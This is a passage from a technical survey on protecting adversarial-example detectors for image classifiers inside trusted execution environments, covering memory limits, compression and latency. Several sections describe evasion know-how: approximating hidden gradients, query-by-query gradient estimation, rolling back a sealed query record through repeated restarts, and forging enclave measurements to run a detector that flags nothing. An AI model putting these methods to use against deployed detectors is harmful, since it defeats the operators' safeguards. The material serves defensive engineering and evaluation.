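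Random upsampling is a weak substitute for the hidden layers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a better method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker trains a small network to imitate the hidden step and uses that network's gradient. Queyrut and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the attacker doesn't know the first layers' weights and has limited time before the server replaces the model, but they leave the test to future work. They also note that many models share the same early layers, which an attacker could try, and that defenders can avoid this risk by training their own.

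For vision transformers, the attacker may not have to train anything. The hidden steps only multiply and add, and the attacker can read their output because the next layer runs outside the enclave. In the two-pixel example, a blank image gives *u* = 5, an image with x₁ = 1 gives 8 and one with x₂ = 1 gives 3, which reveals both weights. A real transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches multiplies each patch's 768 colour values by the same matrix. A 224-by-224 image contains 196 patches, so in principle one blank image and four others are enough to recover the whole matrix. Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding two learned steps, the matrix and the position values, leaves the attacker uncertain. But the position values cancel out when the attacker subtracts the blank image's output, and they don't affect the gradient.

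An attacker can also prepare images on a substitute for the hidden model. Attackers can build substitutes for many detectors too, because the designs are public. Almost nothing about feature squeezing can be kept secret except its threshold, and anyone with ordinary images can train an autoencoder like MagNet's. Meskini and colleagues used a substitute in their attack on electric-vehicle charging data. Transfer is not reliable, though. Queyrut and colleagues cite evidence that an image made to fool a transformer rarely fools a convolutional network, so an attacker who doesn't know the type of model may need several substitutes.

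The attacker can also query the enclave directly. If it returns the detector's score *s*, the attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time:

∂s/∂xᵢ ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h,

where *h* is a small step and eᵢ changes only value *i*. For a 224-by-224 colour image this takes 150,529 queries, or 84 minutes at 30 queries a second. For a CIFAR-10 image it takes 3,073 queries, or less than two minutes. An enclave should therefore release only the verdict and keep the score to itself. This slows the attacker down but is not a complete defence, because some attacks need only labels, including the two that often got past Blacklight.

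All of these methods work because hiding the gradient makes evasive images harder to find but doesn't make the detector more robust against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found the same problem in defences that made gradients useless by other means. Attackers could usually defeat those defences by approximating the gradient. An evaluator should therefore attack the detector with full knowledge of its weights, then measure separately how many more queries or how much more time an attacker needs when the enclave hides them.

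### Keeping a record of past queries

Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) designed *MLCapsule*, which lets a company install its model on a customer's own computer, inside an SGX enclave, so that the customer's data never leaves the machine. They prove that, if the hardware works as specified, the customer can't learn more from the enclave than from the same model on the company's server. Any attack on MLCapsule would therefore also work against the server, so an enclave can at best turn a white-box attacker into a black-box one.

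A company can see the queries that reach its server, but a customer with a local enclave can submit millions of queries without the company seeing them. The enclave therefore has to check for suspicious queries, and Hanzlik and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

One detector is a small neural network that examines each input separately. It is meant to detect images crafted by kennen-io, a method for working out a hidden model's design from its outputs. After training on 4,500 crafted and 4,500 ordinary MNIST images, it classified all 1,000 test images correctly and added 0.832 milliseconds per image. Hanzlik and colleagues point out that kennen-io does not try to be stealthy, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch a stealthy attack.

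The other is PRADA, which looks for model stealing, where an attacker trains a substitute on the target's answers. PRADA compares each query with a stored set of earlier ones and adds it only if it is far enough from all of them. Ordinary queries keep adding to this set, but few of an attacker's do, because many of them resemble one another. PRADA raises an alarm when the set's growth changes. Stateful detectors such as Blacklight use a similar record to catch an attacker searching for an adversarial example.

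Hanzlik and colleagues measured the cost of comparing one new query with 3,000 stored ones, enough for about 5,000 ordinary queries:

| Images | Values per image | Outside SGX | Inside SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 2.6 ms | 35 ms |
| CIFAR photographs | 3,072 | 10.1 ms | 38 ms |
| German traffic signs | 138,675 | 440 ms | 2,200 ms |

Memory probably explains much of the delay for traffic signs. Applications in their version of SGX had about 90 MB of memory, and loading stored data took less than 0.1 seconds for up to 45 MB but much longer for larger amounts. At one byte per value, 3,000 CIFAR images take up 9.2 MB and 3,000 traffic-sign images take up 416 MB. PRADA estimates 1 to 20 MB per client, which is far too low for the traffic-sign images. Storing a short fingerprint of each image would save space, but the designer would have to check that similar images still have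 similar fingerprints.

A query record like this would hardly work for the roadside camera. At 30 frames a second, 5,000 queries cover less than three minutes, and 66 more frames would arrive during one 2.2-second comparison. Successive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so a detector that looks for similar queries would probably treat ordinary video as an attack. Query records suit services where people submit separate files, such as identity checks.

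The record also has to survive a restart. SGX provides sealing, which encrypts data with a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can obtain. The enclave can then store its record on an ordinary disk, where nobody else can read or change it. But sealing doesn't prove that a file is the latest version, so an attacker can roll the record back by giving the enclave an older copy.

Suppose an attack takes 23,075 queries, the average for one of the attacks on Blacklight, and a detector needs 1,000 queries to recognise it. The attacker copies the sealed record at the start, submits 999 queries, stops the enclave and restarts it with the old copy. By restarting 23 times, the attacker completes the attack without triggering an alarm.

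A monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up, prevents this. The enclave raises the counter whenever it saves the record and writes the new value into the sealed file. When it restarts, it rejects a file whose number doesn't match the counter. It must also refuse to start without a file if the counter shows that one should exist. Hanzlik and colleagues mention hardware counters and distributed software as possible solutions.

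The enclave also has to save each query to its record before answering it. If it saved only after every 100 queries, an attacker could cut the power after 99 and keep the answers, with none of those queries recorded. An attacker could also run several copies of the enclave at once, each with its own short record, unless all the copies depend on the same counter.

### What leaks out of an enclave

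The detector's verdict itself gives an attacker information. In gated detection, the attacker can infer it from whether the system releases an answer. In passive detection, the enclave can encrypt its alarm for the owner, so the attacker doesn't learn which images the detector flagged.

Timing can reveal the verdict even when the enclave encrypts it. PatchCleanser, for example, takes longer when masked copies of an image get different labels. An attacker who measures response times could tell which images caused a disagreement and adjust the next one. The enclave could hide the difference by making every image take as long as the slowest, but this would delay all the others.

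Memory access patterns reveal even more. In *PRIVADO*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) examined neural networks running in SGX with an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. The software wrote to memory only when it had to replace a number, so someone who controlled the operating system could see different patterns for different images. The researchers trained a simple model to guess the label from these patterns, without decrypting the image or the answer. It was right for 97% of MNIST images and 71% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the networks' own accuracies of 99% and 79%.

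A detector built from the same kind of network would probably leak its verdict in the same way. PRIVADO rewrites the code so that it performs the same memory accesses whatever the input, which made 11 networks 17.18% slower on average. Watching for signs of an attack is less dependable. In *On the Challenges of Detecting Side-Channel Attacks in SGX*, Jiang, Soriente and Karame (2020) recovered about 55% of the predictions of a decision-tree program in an enclave without existing monitoring tools detecting the attack.

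The weights can leak as well. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer of a small network running in SGX. They needed full control of the operating system, but neither physical access nor the network's output. After about 20 queries per parameter, the average error was below 1%, although the worst value was off by 4.5. With 55 queries per parameter, the largest error fell to 0.15.

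Spielman and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that an enclave can keep a model's first layers secret, which Pelta's protection depends on. They did not attack Pelta itself, though. Their network had only 11 inputs and an activation function that reveals a lot through its memory accesses, and they recovered only partial information about deeper layers. They also assumed that the attacker knew the enclave's source code, which is a normal assumption for SGX. Detectors small enough for an enclave may be at particular risk because they have few parameters to recover.

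Programmers can prevent this leak, but Spielman and colleagues found that popular machine-learning libraries often fail to. In one library, a common activation function was safe or unsafe depending on the compiler's optimisation setting. Newer hardware alone would not solve the problem. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, but Spielman and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the same kind of monitoring on TDX and on AMD's SEV.

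Some systems leak secrets even if the enclave hardware has no flaws. To save time, they send disguised calculations from the enclave to an ordinary graphics processor. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show that reusing the secret random values that disguise the calculations exposes the model's weights. They recovered one layer's secrets from the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

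### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks break the isolation of server TEEs. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that Battering RAM and WireTap affected SGX and SEV-SNP in 2025. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, which defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed an attack using hardware that costs $159 in parts. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two more attacks on AMD processors that November.

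| Attack | Outcome | Access needed | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM and WireTap (2025) | Broke SGX and SEV-SNP protections | Physical access to install a device on the memory connection | Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Made SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPU protection untrustworthy | Control of the operating system and about three minutes with the machine | Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope |
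| DDRop (2026) | Broke memory integrity on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; on TDX, also exposed private memory and forged measurements | Control of the server's software and one brief visit | Disclosure coordinated with Intel and AMD |
| Mior (2026) | Read and changed SEV-SNP memory; forged attestation reports | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card | Firmware dated 12 August; platform update for server makers planned for December |
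| Skyfall (2026) | Recovered data from SEV-SNP machines, including a disk-encryption key | Control of the hypervisor | Microcode dated 12 August; platform update for server makers planned for November |

Shib Magazine's *The Phantom Threat* is the source for Intel and AMD's position on physical attacks, and it also reports that Intel advises customers to check how the host physically protects a machine. Guards and locked racks can protect a machine in a data centre, but not a camera on a roadside pole. None of these attacks targeted TrustZone, but TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who takes the camera down may have an easier job than these researchers did.

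Mior and Skyfall are harder to dismiss because they don't require tampering with the memory hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. The evidence comes from a single Zen 5 processor, although the researchers think the two previous generations may be vulnerable too. Skyfall also lets privileged software recover data from inside the processor, according to the researchers' summary, *SKYFALL*.

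Forging an enclave's measurement is worse for a detector than reading its memory, because it defeats the protection against tampering that is the main reason to use an enclave. An attacker who reads the memory gets the weights and can then use every gradient-based attack that the enclave was supposed to prevent. With a forged measurement, the attacker can run a modified detector, such as one whose threshold is too high to flag anything, while the owner's checks still report the approved version.

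DDRop could also interfere with a detector's record of queries. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that the affected server designs can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest data. In principle, an attacker could therefore make a running detector lose recent queries without restarting it, and a counter that the enclave checks only at startup would not reveal the loss. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read its data.

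Secrecy is also hard to restore once it is lost. If a thousand cameras run the same detector, an attacker who extracts the weights from one of them, perhaps a stolen one, can prepare inputs that evade the detector on all the rest. A firmware update can repair the enclave, but the attacker still has the weights, so the owner would also have to train a new detector and install it on every camera.

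## How large a detector fits in protected memory?

A TEE can protect tens of kilobytes of memory on a microcontroller and tens of gigabytes or more on a server. A detector in a data centre can therefore be almost any size, but one on the roadside camera may have only a few megabytes for its weights, working data and code.

### Protected memory by platform

| Platform | Protected memory | Available to an application |
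|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q (microcontroller board) | 64 KB | Less than 64 KB |
| STM32MP15 (embedded processor) | 256 KB | Depends on swapping |
| Grapeboard (single-board computer) | 5 MB | Less than 5 MB |
| HiKey960 (board comparable to a phone) | 16 MB | 14 MB |
| Example configuration of OP-TEE | 32 MB | 30 MB |
| Early SGX | 128 MB | About 100 MB |
| Later SGX servers | Tens of gigabytes or more | Most of it |
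| Confidential virtual machines | The virtual machine's own memory | Most of it |

The smallest protected memories can't hold an ordinary photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 151 KB at one byte per value, while the microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues used has 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. Even their 76 KB ResNet model, which is tiny for an image classifier, was too large for the secure memory.

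Larger Arm chips usually run a small operating system in the secure world, commonly OP-TEE. OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a 32 MB configuration, and Trusted Firmware's *Porting guidelines* use the same size as an example for new boards. The size is adjustable, and many systems have less. On an emulated Arm machine, applications get 7 MB by default, and Apache Teaclave's *Expanding TA Secure Memory on QEMUv8* shows how to raise this to 27 MB by changing the firmware and configuration. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used the HiKey960 and the Grapeboard. On the Grapeboard, the output layer of a network with 1,000 labels took up 4 of the 5 MB available.

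On the STM32MP15, OP-TEE itself needs more than the 256 KB of secure internal memory, according to STMicroelectronics. It could run in the external memory chips, but the processor doesn't encrypt the data stored there. OP-TEE can instead keep in internal memory only the parts it is using and swap in others as needed. The same choice between more space and better protection against physical attack may arise for a camera on a public pole.

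In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis used an early version of SGX on a desktop processor. They note that newer versions can have far more memory but protect it only partly against physical attacks. DDRop exploited this kind of weakness.

### Why secure memory is small, and what happens when it runs out

Nothing else on the device can use memory that belongs to the secure world. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *ShadowNet* that OP-TEE usually reserves only a small part of the device's memory so that ordinary applications still run well. This was enough for TrustZone's original uses, such as protecting encryption keys, but the AlexNet classifier they tested takes up 242 MB.

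Another reason is that TrustZone's memory controller can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *TZ-LLM*, 2026). Once a device has been running for a while, its free memory is scattered in small pieces, so manufacturers usually reserve the secure memory at start-up, when large stretches are still free. The normal world can't use this reserved memory even when the secure world is idle.

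When an OP-TEE application requests more memory than its share, the request normally fails. An SGX enclave can keep running after it outgrows the protected memory, because the system encrypts some of its pages (small blocks of fixed size) and moves them to ordinary memory. When the enclave needs one of those pages again, the system has to bring it back and decrypt it, usually after moving another page out.

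Paging keeps the program running but slows it down. In Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis's tests, it had little effect on models that fitted, or nearly fitted, in protected memory. EfficientNet V2, which needed about 530 MB, ran 3.65 times slower than outside SGX, and the other large models ran 2.15 to 2.38 times slower. An oversized detector in SGX may therefore be too slow to process camera frames as they arrive.

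### A memory budget for the detector

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, calculate the secure memory for a neural network as

secure memory = weights + intermediate results + secure operating system.

A detector may also need reference statistics, such as the average activations for each label. If the table above already excludes the operating system's share, the weights, intermediate results, statistics and detector code must all fit in the memory it lists.

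ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, so its weights take up 102.4 MB at four bytes each. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, usually as one of 256 levels, which takes one byte and reduces the total to 25.6 MB.

Intermediate results depend on the software. The activations of one large layer can take up 3.2 MB. The layer's input has to be in memory at the same time, and networks such as ResNet also keep an earlier result to add back later. An allowance of 10 MB is reasonable for software that frees each result as soon as possible, or 2.5 MB if the activations also take one byte each. A minimal code library adds about 0.2 MB. This gives the following totals:

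| Network | Weights, 4 bytes | Total, 4 bytes | Weights, 1 byte | Total, 1 byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (25.6 million parameters) | 102 MB | 113 MB | 26 MB | 28 MB |
| DenseNet-121 (8.1 million) | 32 MB | 43 MB | 8 MB | 11 MB |
| EfficientNet-B0 (5.3 million) | 21 MB | 31 MB | 5 MB | 8 MB |

At four bytes per value, none of the three models fits in the 30 MB that OP-TEE's example leaves for applications, although EfficientNet-B0 comes close. At one byte per value, ResNet-50 fits with less than 2 MB to spare, and the other two would also fit on the HiKey960.

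Running a model can take much more memory than its file size suggests. Xie and colleagues calculated that MobileNet needs 133.1 MB, although its file is only 17 MB, and that ResNet-18 needs 144.5 MB, although its file is 44 MB. Their library probably gives every layer its own space for results instead of reusing it. The code can also be large. The library and mathematical functions that they compiled for the secure world take up about 0.16 MB, but the package that Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis load into SGX takes up 59 MB and leaves only about 41 MB for the model. An engineer should therefore measure peak memory on the device rather than rely on the size of the model file.

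A detector's reference statistics can take up more memory than the network. The Mahalanobis method's covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of activations, from about 1 MB for 512 activations to 16.8 MB for the 2,048 in ResNet-50's last hidden layer. LID uses 100 ordinary images, and storing their full activations for a single layer of 802,816 units would take 321 MB.

The next table combines these figures. It assumes one byte per value for the classifier and four bytes for the reference statistics.

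| Detector and classifier | Estimated memory | Smallest suitable platform |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet's smallest autoencoder for handwritten digits, without a classifier | 26 KB plus code | Microcontroller |
| Feature squeezing with EfficientNet-B0 | 8 MB | HiKey960 |
| Feature squeezing with ResNet-50 | 28 MB | OP-TEE with 32 MB |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer of ResNet-50 | At least 45 MB | Early SGX |
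| SID with two networks the size of ResNet-50 | 54 MB | Early SGX |
| LID on one large layer of ResNet-50 | 349 MB | Later SGX or a confidential virtual machine |
| Kernel density with ResNet-50 and 50,000 training images | 438 MB | Later SGX or a confidential virtual machine |
| APEX | 8.6 GB of graphics memory | GPU TEE |

The Mahalanobis estimate is a minimum because the full method also computes a gradient, which requires keeping results from many layers in memory at once. The two detectors listed for early SGX would also need a small code library. That would leave only 41 MB for the model, so neither would fit in protected memory.

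For the roadside camera, feature squeezing with a small quantised classifier is the most realistic of these options. It was not the most accurate detector even in ordinary tests, so limited memory affects accuracy as well as speed.

### Shrinking the network

Quantising the weights from four bytes to one cuts their size by a factor of four. Saving more requires changing the network, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. One common method is distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one's outputs.

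Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, combine distillation and quantisation with a third method, factorisation. A layer's weights form a matrix of *n* rows and *m* columns. TEE-X replaces it with the product of two thinner matrices,

W ≈ A·B,

where *A* has *n* rows and *h* columns, and *B* has *h* rows and *m* columns. Instead of *n·m* numbers, the enclave then stores *h·(n + m)*. A matrix of 384 by 1,536 has 589,824 entries, but with *h* = 128 the two smaller matrices have only 245,760. If each number also takes four bits instead of 32, the storage falls from 2.36 MB to 0.12 MB.

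A smaller *h* saves more space but makes the approximation worse. To decide how to divide the budget among layers, TEE-X adds random noise to one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. It sorts the layers into three groups by sensitivity and gives more sensitive groups a larger share. Training then adjusts the factorised network to give the correct labels and to match the outputs of both the original network and its individual layers.

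Wilson and colleagues tested TEE-X with OP-TEE on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for embedded AI. They used two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer:

| Network and images | Original size | Original accuracy | Compressed size | Compressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 82.7 MB | 97.3% | 3.5 MB | 96.5% |
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-10, strongest compression | 82.7 MB | 97.3% | 1.8 MB | 94.6% |
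| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 327.3 MB | 97.6% | 12.8 MB | 97.2% |
| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-10, strongest compression | 327.3 MB | 97.6% | 5.8 MB | 95.6% |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet | 84.1 MB | 79.7% | 4.6 MB | 76.4% |

Dividing the budget among layers by sensitivity mattered most at the strongest compression. When every layer of DeiT-Small received the same share, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% instead of 94.6%. TEE-X also did better than simpler methods on ImageNet. Quantisation to two bits gave a 6.2 MB model with 71.9% accuracy, and pruning, which removes parts of the network, gave a 33 MB model with 60.5%.

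Peak memory shrank much less than the model files. In the mildest of the three CIFAR-10 settings, the weights of DeiT-Small became 24 times smaller, but peak memory fell only sevenfold, from 155 to 22 MB. The 1.8 MB version still needed 10 MB while running. Once the weights are this small, intermediate results probably take up most of the space, and compressing the weights further has little effect. Both versions would fit in OP-TEE's 30 MB, but only the smaller one would fit on the HiKey960.

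### Loading one piece at a time

An enclave can also run a network that is too large for its memory by loading a few layers, computing their output, and replacing them with the next few. This doesn't change the weights, so the accuracy should stay the same.

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis built InferONNX to split a neural network into pieces that fit in early SGX's protected memory. Before inference, it goes through the network's operations from last to first, adding up their estimated memory, and starts a new piece when the next operation would exceed the limit. Operations that need an unusual amount of memory get their own piece. The server stores the encrypted pieces on disk, and the enclave loads and decrypts them in order, passing each piece's output to the next.

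All eight of their test models stayed below about 100 MB when split in this way:

| Model | Size on disk | Pieces | Speed compared with loading the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 31.2 MB | 31 | 1.46 times as fast |
| EfficientNet Lite4 | 49.5 MB | 36 | 1.48 times as fast |
| Inception V3 | 90.9 MB | 23 | 2.64 times as fast |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 MB | 77 | 4.04 times as fast |

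DenseNet121 had to be split into more pieces than Inception V3, although its file is a third as large, which is another reason not to judge memory needs by file size.

The speed gains are relative to an enclave that loads the whole model from disk for every request. For large models, keeping the whole model in the enclave between requests was 3.84 to 6.2 times as fast as loading it each time, even with paging. Splitting the model saves protected memory, but an enclave that can page would probably be faster if it kept the whole model loaded.

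TrustZone devices may not have that choice, and repeated loading is demanding on a camera. Loading ResNet-50 with one-byte weights for each of 30 frames a second means reading and decrypting 768 MB a second. A detector that uses feature squeezing could at least pass the original frame and all its squeezed copies through one piece of the model before loading the next, so the extra copies wouldn't require more loading.

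Splitting the network between operations doesn't help if a single operation needs more memory than the enclave has, as Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis acknowledge. The engineer would then have to split the operation itself, which InferONNX doesn't do.

### Making secure memory larger

Engineers can increase the size of OP-TEE's secure memory by changing a setting. Xie and colleagues did this with Smart-Zone on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which has 1 GB of memory, about 16 MB of it secure by default. They calculated how much memory each model needed and enlarged the secure region to 93.6 MB for Darknet Reference, 133.1 MB for MobileNet and 144.5 MB for ResNet-18. Each model then ran entirely in the secure world with its original weights. The region for ResNet-18 made about a seventh of the device's memory unavailable to other programs.

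Enlarging the secure region had two side effects. The first was that it could overlap with the memory the two worlds share to exchange data, and normal-world code might then read secrets there. Smart-Zone gives the secure region the highest priority, so the hardware treats any overlap as secure.

The second was slower calls into the secure world. OP-TEE rebuilt its page tables, which record where each part of memory is, on every call. A call took 2 milliseconds with 16 MB of secure memory but 57 milliseconds with 500 MB, longer than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames. Smart-Zone builds the tables once per session instead, which cut the time to 0.14 milliseconds regardless of memory size. This is safe on a device that runs only one secure application at a time, but Xie and colleagues explain that rebuilding the tables on every call prevents several threads from blocking each other.

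TZ-LLM, a system by Wang and colleagues that protects language models on phones and similar devices, enlarges secure memory only while a model is running. It uses a Linux feature that sets aside a contiguous region of memory but lets ordinary programs use it as long as Linux can move their data elsewhere. When the model starts, Linux moves that data out and the secure world takes over the region.

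For an 8 GB model, a simple version of this process took 11.6 seconds before the model could start running. Clearing the memory took 4.2 seconds, reading the model took 4.1, and decrypting it took 0.9. Starting the software took most of the remaining time. TZ-LLM hides much of the delay by computing the first layers while later ones are still loading. If there is room, it also keeps some early layers in secure memory between uses.

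At the same speeds, clearing, reading and decrypting would take about 0.11 seconds for ResNet-50 stored at four bytes per weight. That is acceptable for a phone that checks one face when its owner unlocks it. The roadside camera needs the detector for every frame and would never give the memory back, so a larger fixed reservation makes more sense there. Borrowing memory also lets malware stop the detector. Normal-world Linux has to release the memory, and malware that has compromised Linux could block the release, although gated detection would make this noticeable.

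Microcontrollers can use ordinary memory too. Kiri and colleagues store the confidential part of their model in the normal world's memory, and secure-world code marks that memory as secure whenever the model is idle. Just before the model runs, the code makes the memory ordinary again and turns off interrupts, so no other program can run and read it. This lets the model use more memory than the secure world has, but the chip can do nothing else during each classification, which took 1.2 seconds.

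### Does compression change a detector's error rates?

The tests of TEE-X, Smart-Zone and InferONNX all used classifiers, so they don't show how often a compressed detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. Wilson and colleagues measured the effect of keeping a model's weights secret, rather than of compression. Their attacks fooled DeiT-Base in 99.4% of cases when the attacker knew the weights and in 60% when the attacker did not.

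Compression probably affects detection, because many detectors measure small differences in activations or outputs, and compression changes those values even if the label stays the same. If the software rounds activations between 0 and 6 to 256 levels, the levels are about 0.024 apart and the typical rounding error is about 0.007. An error that small is unlikely to change the label when a classifier scores "stop" well above "speed limit".

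Rounding error can matter a lot to the Mahalanobis method, which gives the most weight to directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. If the standard deviation in one direction is 0.005, that direction adds 1 on average to an ordinary image's squared distance. With the rounding error it adds about 2.8, so a detector that kept its old threshold could flag many more ordinary frames.

The engineer can recalculate the statistics with the compressed network, which should bring the false alarms back down but can't restore the detail that rounding removed. The standard deviation in that direction then rises to about 0.008. A perturbation that shifts the activations by 0.015 used to add 9 to the squared distance and now adds only about 3, so the detector may miss it.

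The first compressed version of DeiT-Small in the table had an error rate 0.8 percentage points higher than the original's. If a detector's false positive rate rose by the same amount, the camera would raise about 870 more false alarms an hour at 30 frames a second. An engineer should therefore run the original and compressed detectors on the same ordinary and manipulated images, adjust the compressed detector's threshold until its false positive rate matches the original's, and compare how many attacks each one catches.

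## How much delay does protected execution add?

A detector that fits in protected memory can still be too slow. The roadside camera delivers a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds. If one processor both labels and checks every frame, the two jobs together must take less than that on average, or unprocessed frames pile up. Reaction time is less of a problem, because a car at 50 km/h moves only 46 centimetres in 33 milliseconds. A warning two or three frames late would usually still be useful.

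Most of the delays that protection adds are small. The large one occurs because many TEEs lack a graphics processor or neural accelerator, so work that would take a few milliseconds can take a hundred or more.

### Where the time goes

Calling a function in an SGX enclave typically takes 17,000 processor cycles, according to *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022). At 3 GHz that is 5.7 microseconds, which hardly matters once per frame. The delay is longer for a program that keeps leaving the enclave, for example to read files through the operating system. *SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless* (2023) reports that each such exit takes up to 14,000 cycles, mainly because the processor flushes its caches and stored address translations. A thousand exits per frame would take up to 4.7 milliseconds. "Switchless" calls avoid these exits by leaving the request in shared memory for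 a thread outside the enclave to handle.

These delays can change after installation. *Speeding up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications* (2021) reports that Intel's fixes for security flaws in SGX made enclave transitions slower. An engineer should therefore repeat the timing tests after an update.

On TrustZone, a call into OP-TEE can take several milliseconds without a fix such as Smart-Zone's. *TensorShield* (2025) found that switching between worlds takes longer as the two worlds share more memory, but the delay is still trivial compared with the time it takes to run a neural network.

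The frame also has to be copied into the enclave. *HyperEnclave* (2022) found that the overhead of this extra copy grows almost linearly with the amount of data. If the frame arrives encrypted, the enclave has to decrypt it too. A server core that decrypts 10 GB a second needs 15 microseconds for a 224-by-224 colour image and 0.6 milliseconds for a full-HD frame. On a cheap chip that decrypts only 0.5 GB a second (an assumed figure), the full-HD frame would take 12 milliseconds, over a third of the time available.

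Paging slows only detectors that outgrow their protected memory, but lost parallelism affects even small ones. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) explains that an OP-TEE application can't start a second thread. A program that divides its work evenly among four cores could therefore take up to four times as long in OP-TEE. The single-thread limit would slow PatchBlock, for example.

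Software choices can also add delay. Arm processors have vector instructions, called Neon, that can process sixteen one-byte values at once, but Wilson and colleagues had to build OP-TEE with a special option before TEE-X could use them. Vandenberghe and colleagues avoided rewriting their models for OP-TEE by compiling them to WebAssembly, a portable program format, but this added 6% to inference time.

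### Running a network without an accelerator

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) compared the speed of six networks in an SGX enclave on an Intel Xeon processor and on an unprotected NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. The networks took up to 36.1 times as long in the enclave. Most of that gap comes from the hardware, since an ordinary processor is much slower than a graphics card at this work even without an enclave.

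The measured overhead is far smaller when the protected and unprotected runs use the same processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the language model Llama2 7B on a Xeon server and found that SGX added 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX added 5.5% to 10.7%. These figures exclude the slowdown from moving a model off a graphics card, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 5% overhead for a detector that runs 30 times slower than it did on the customer's graphics card.

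Storing each weight in one byte doesn't guarantee speed either. When Chrapek and colleagues turned off the processor's matrix unit, the one-byte version of Llama2 had up to 1,700% more latency, because the software lacked well-optimised code for processing one-byte values without it.

On small devices the gap can look even wider. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) protects computation on the small Mali graphics processor of a HiKey960 board, and it ran 16 to 172 times faster than inference without acceleration. The baseline was probably slow partly because of poor code. On the same board, *TensorShield* found that small operations ran faster on the main processor than on the graphics processor. A very small detector may therefore lose little speed by staying on the main processor, but one that reruns the whole classifier would lose a lot.

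One workaround is to send disguised calculations to an unprotected graphics processor. *Amulet* (2025) reports that this was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. The detector then depends on hardware that the attacker may control.

### Giving the enclave its own accelerator

Inference with SecDeep took 3 to 5 times as long as on the unprotected graphics processor. Later designs have added much less delay. StrongBox, described in *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), gives a protected task exclusive use of an Arm graphics processor. It added 4.70% to 15.26% to the running time of a set of general computing tasks.

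*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) protects a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator built into many phone chips. Its enclave is a small virtual machine isolated by a trusted hypervisor instead of TrustZone's secure world. When the enclave needs the NPU, the hypervisor gives it exclusive, direct access, then resets the NPU afterwards to erase leftover data. Handing the NPU over and taking it back each took less than 0.04 milliseconds on the RK3588S chip.

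Interrupts cause most of the remaining delay. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the main processor, which has to do that step. The interrupt goes to the normal operating system first and only then to the enclave, which makes delivery 3.7 times as slow as without protection. ASGARD therefore reorders the network so that unsupported operations run together where possible. The table shows the effect on six networks:

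| Network | Exits from the enclave, before and after reordering | Added latency before | Added latency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 → 1 | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| InceptionV3 | 10 → 10 | 2.62% | 2.62% |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 → 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 → 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 → 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 → 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

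The two Lite Transformer networks slowed down the most because they finish quickly but exit often. A detector could have the same problem, since an NPU may not support a median filter or a nearest-neighbour search, and each of these steps could then trigger an exit.

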